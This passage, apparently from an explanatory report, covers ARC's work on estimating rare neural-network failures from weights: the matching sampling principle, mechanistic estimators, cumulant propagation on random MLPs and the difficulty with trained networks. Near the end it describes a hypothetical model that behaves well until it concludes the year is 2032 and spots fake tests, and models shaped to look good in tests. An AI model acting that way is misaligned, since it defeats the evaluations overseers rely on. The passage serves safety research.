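When Λ is 0.1 percentage points, the limit rises to about 12%. When Λ is 0.5 points, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The choice of distance check also matters, because an attack program, unlike a verifier, can miss a closer image with a different label. With either check, the result leaves out images below the chosen confidence level and a small share of those above it.

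### Computing behaviour from the weights

The methods so far evaluate a classifier mainly by running it on samples. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton studied extrapolation to rare outputs, is trying to replace those samples with calculations from the model's weights.

In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrated the potential gain with a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10^18. A tester could estimate the three probabilities with roughly three million samples, but would need about 10^18 to see a catastrophe. Butler and Finelli objected to assuming independence because nobody could establish it by testing at such low rates. ARC wants to establish it from the model's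 weights instead.

Another example is a program that takes 100 bits and outputs 1 for 49% of the 2^100 possible inputs. Distinguishing this from 50% by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the program's structure shows that only the first ten bits affect the output, running it once for each of their 1,024 possible settings gives the exact percentage.

ARC conjectures that knowledge of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. For any type of network, there should be an estimator, a program that receives the weights and a short explanation of their structure. Given the computing time needed for *k* random runs, its average squared error should be no larger than that of the average of those runs, which is

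(variance of the network's output)/*k*.

The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and no human has to understand it. ARC requires the estimator to be accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network, to prevent the explanation from simply containing the answer.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", meaning that it never extrapolates from checked inputs to unchecked ones. Suppose a network takes *n* bits and outputs 1 on all of the 100 inputs tried, while the explanation gives no reason to expect anything but 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average output, while a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^*n*, because it counts only the 1s already seen. An obvious objection is that the network might in fact always output 1. ARC's answer is that there must then be a structural reason, which a good explanation would include.

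ARC aims only to match sampling because the principle has to hold even for networks with little structure to exploit. It expects an estimator that meets this goal to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure.

### Results on random networks

The network ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), from the discussion of verification, shows how such a calculation can work. If each input is drawn independently from a standard bell curve, the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ follows a bell curve with a variance of 2. The average of ReLU over a bell curve centred on zero is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), which is 0.564 here, so the network's average output is twice that, or 1.128. This calculation requires no runs of the network, whereas the average of 10,000 random runs would typically be off by about 0.009.

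In a deeper network the quantities no longer follow exact bell curves. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, carries a set of summary statistics from each layer to the next. The simplest are averages, variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones describe relationships among several neurons at once. Including more of them usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows in theory and in experiments that this approach beats sampling on networks with random weights. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next.) The experiments included networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The advantage over sampling was larger for rarer events, where random checks are weakest. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for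 wide random MLPs* also reports demonstrations of estimating low probabilities and training networks with such estimates.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers other random problems, such as the chance that a random input passes a series of random linear tests. ARC has also announced a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for improving on its algorithms for random networks.

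These results measure average accuracy over random weights. Unlike a random sample, they don't give a confidence bound for a particular network. Compact proofs guarantee a bound, but lose precision by assuming that small leftover errors combine in the worst way. ARC's estimators treat these errors as noise that mostly cancels out, which gives tighter estimates that can be wrong if the errors are related.

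### Why trained classifiers are harder

Training creates relationships among the weights that random networks don't have. It can make the higher statistics large, so an estimator can't safely ignore them. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction and predicts that the step to trained networks will be much harder. By late 2025, ARC had made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights was trained, but had not solved the problem.

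In a later overview, a researcher at ARC writes that the organisation doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into a useful explanation. He says continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC also has no formal definition of "mechanistic", which makes the principle hard to prove or refute in general.

A good explanation of a network may exist but be too hard to find. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide its workings in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation while the network is being trained, and thinks this might take about as much computing as the training itself. The bank that buys a finished classifier from a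 dishonest developer couldn't use this approach, because it would not be able to observe the training.

An estimate of a rare failure is also only as useful as the input distribution behind it. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester who writes fake news from 2032 may get some detail wrong and so reveal the test. Hilton suggests randomising the details the tester is unsure of, so that at least a few of the documents would be convincing. The estimator would then only need to detect from the model's structure that some documents would trigger the change, without having to find one.

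A questioner asked why knowing the chance of a catastrophe on an ordinary distribution would help much in estimating it on a more adversarial one. Hilton replied that any kind of adversarial training has much the same problem, because the tester has to come up with plausible situations. The comparison is fair, but it means that a tester using this method still has to imagine the kind of situation in which the model fails, even though there is less need to find the exact failing input.

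For a message classifier, the distribution is what people write, and no formula describes it. ARC accepts that it would have to learn this distribution from samples. The researcher argues that this is safer than judging the model by samples, because training may have shaped the model to look good in tests, while nothing has shaped the data that way. He says ARC has spent little time on the problem so far.

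A random network with 256 inputs and four hidden layers of 256 neurons each has about 260,000 weights. Redwood's injury classifier, which was small even for 2022, had more than 1,000 times as many. It was also a trained transformer that read text, while the random networks were MLPs with inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

Finally, an estimator needs a program that defines failure. ARC's proposal uses a detector, possibly built from language models, that classifies each output as catastrophic or not. The estimator would then estimate how often the detector reports a catastrophe, which includes false alarms and excludes any catastrophes the detector misses. In the running example, a perfect estimator could calculate how often the classifier flags a message. To calculate how often the classifier is wrong, it would need a second program that recognises harmful messages, and people would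 have to check that program's labels by hand.
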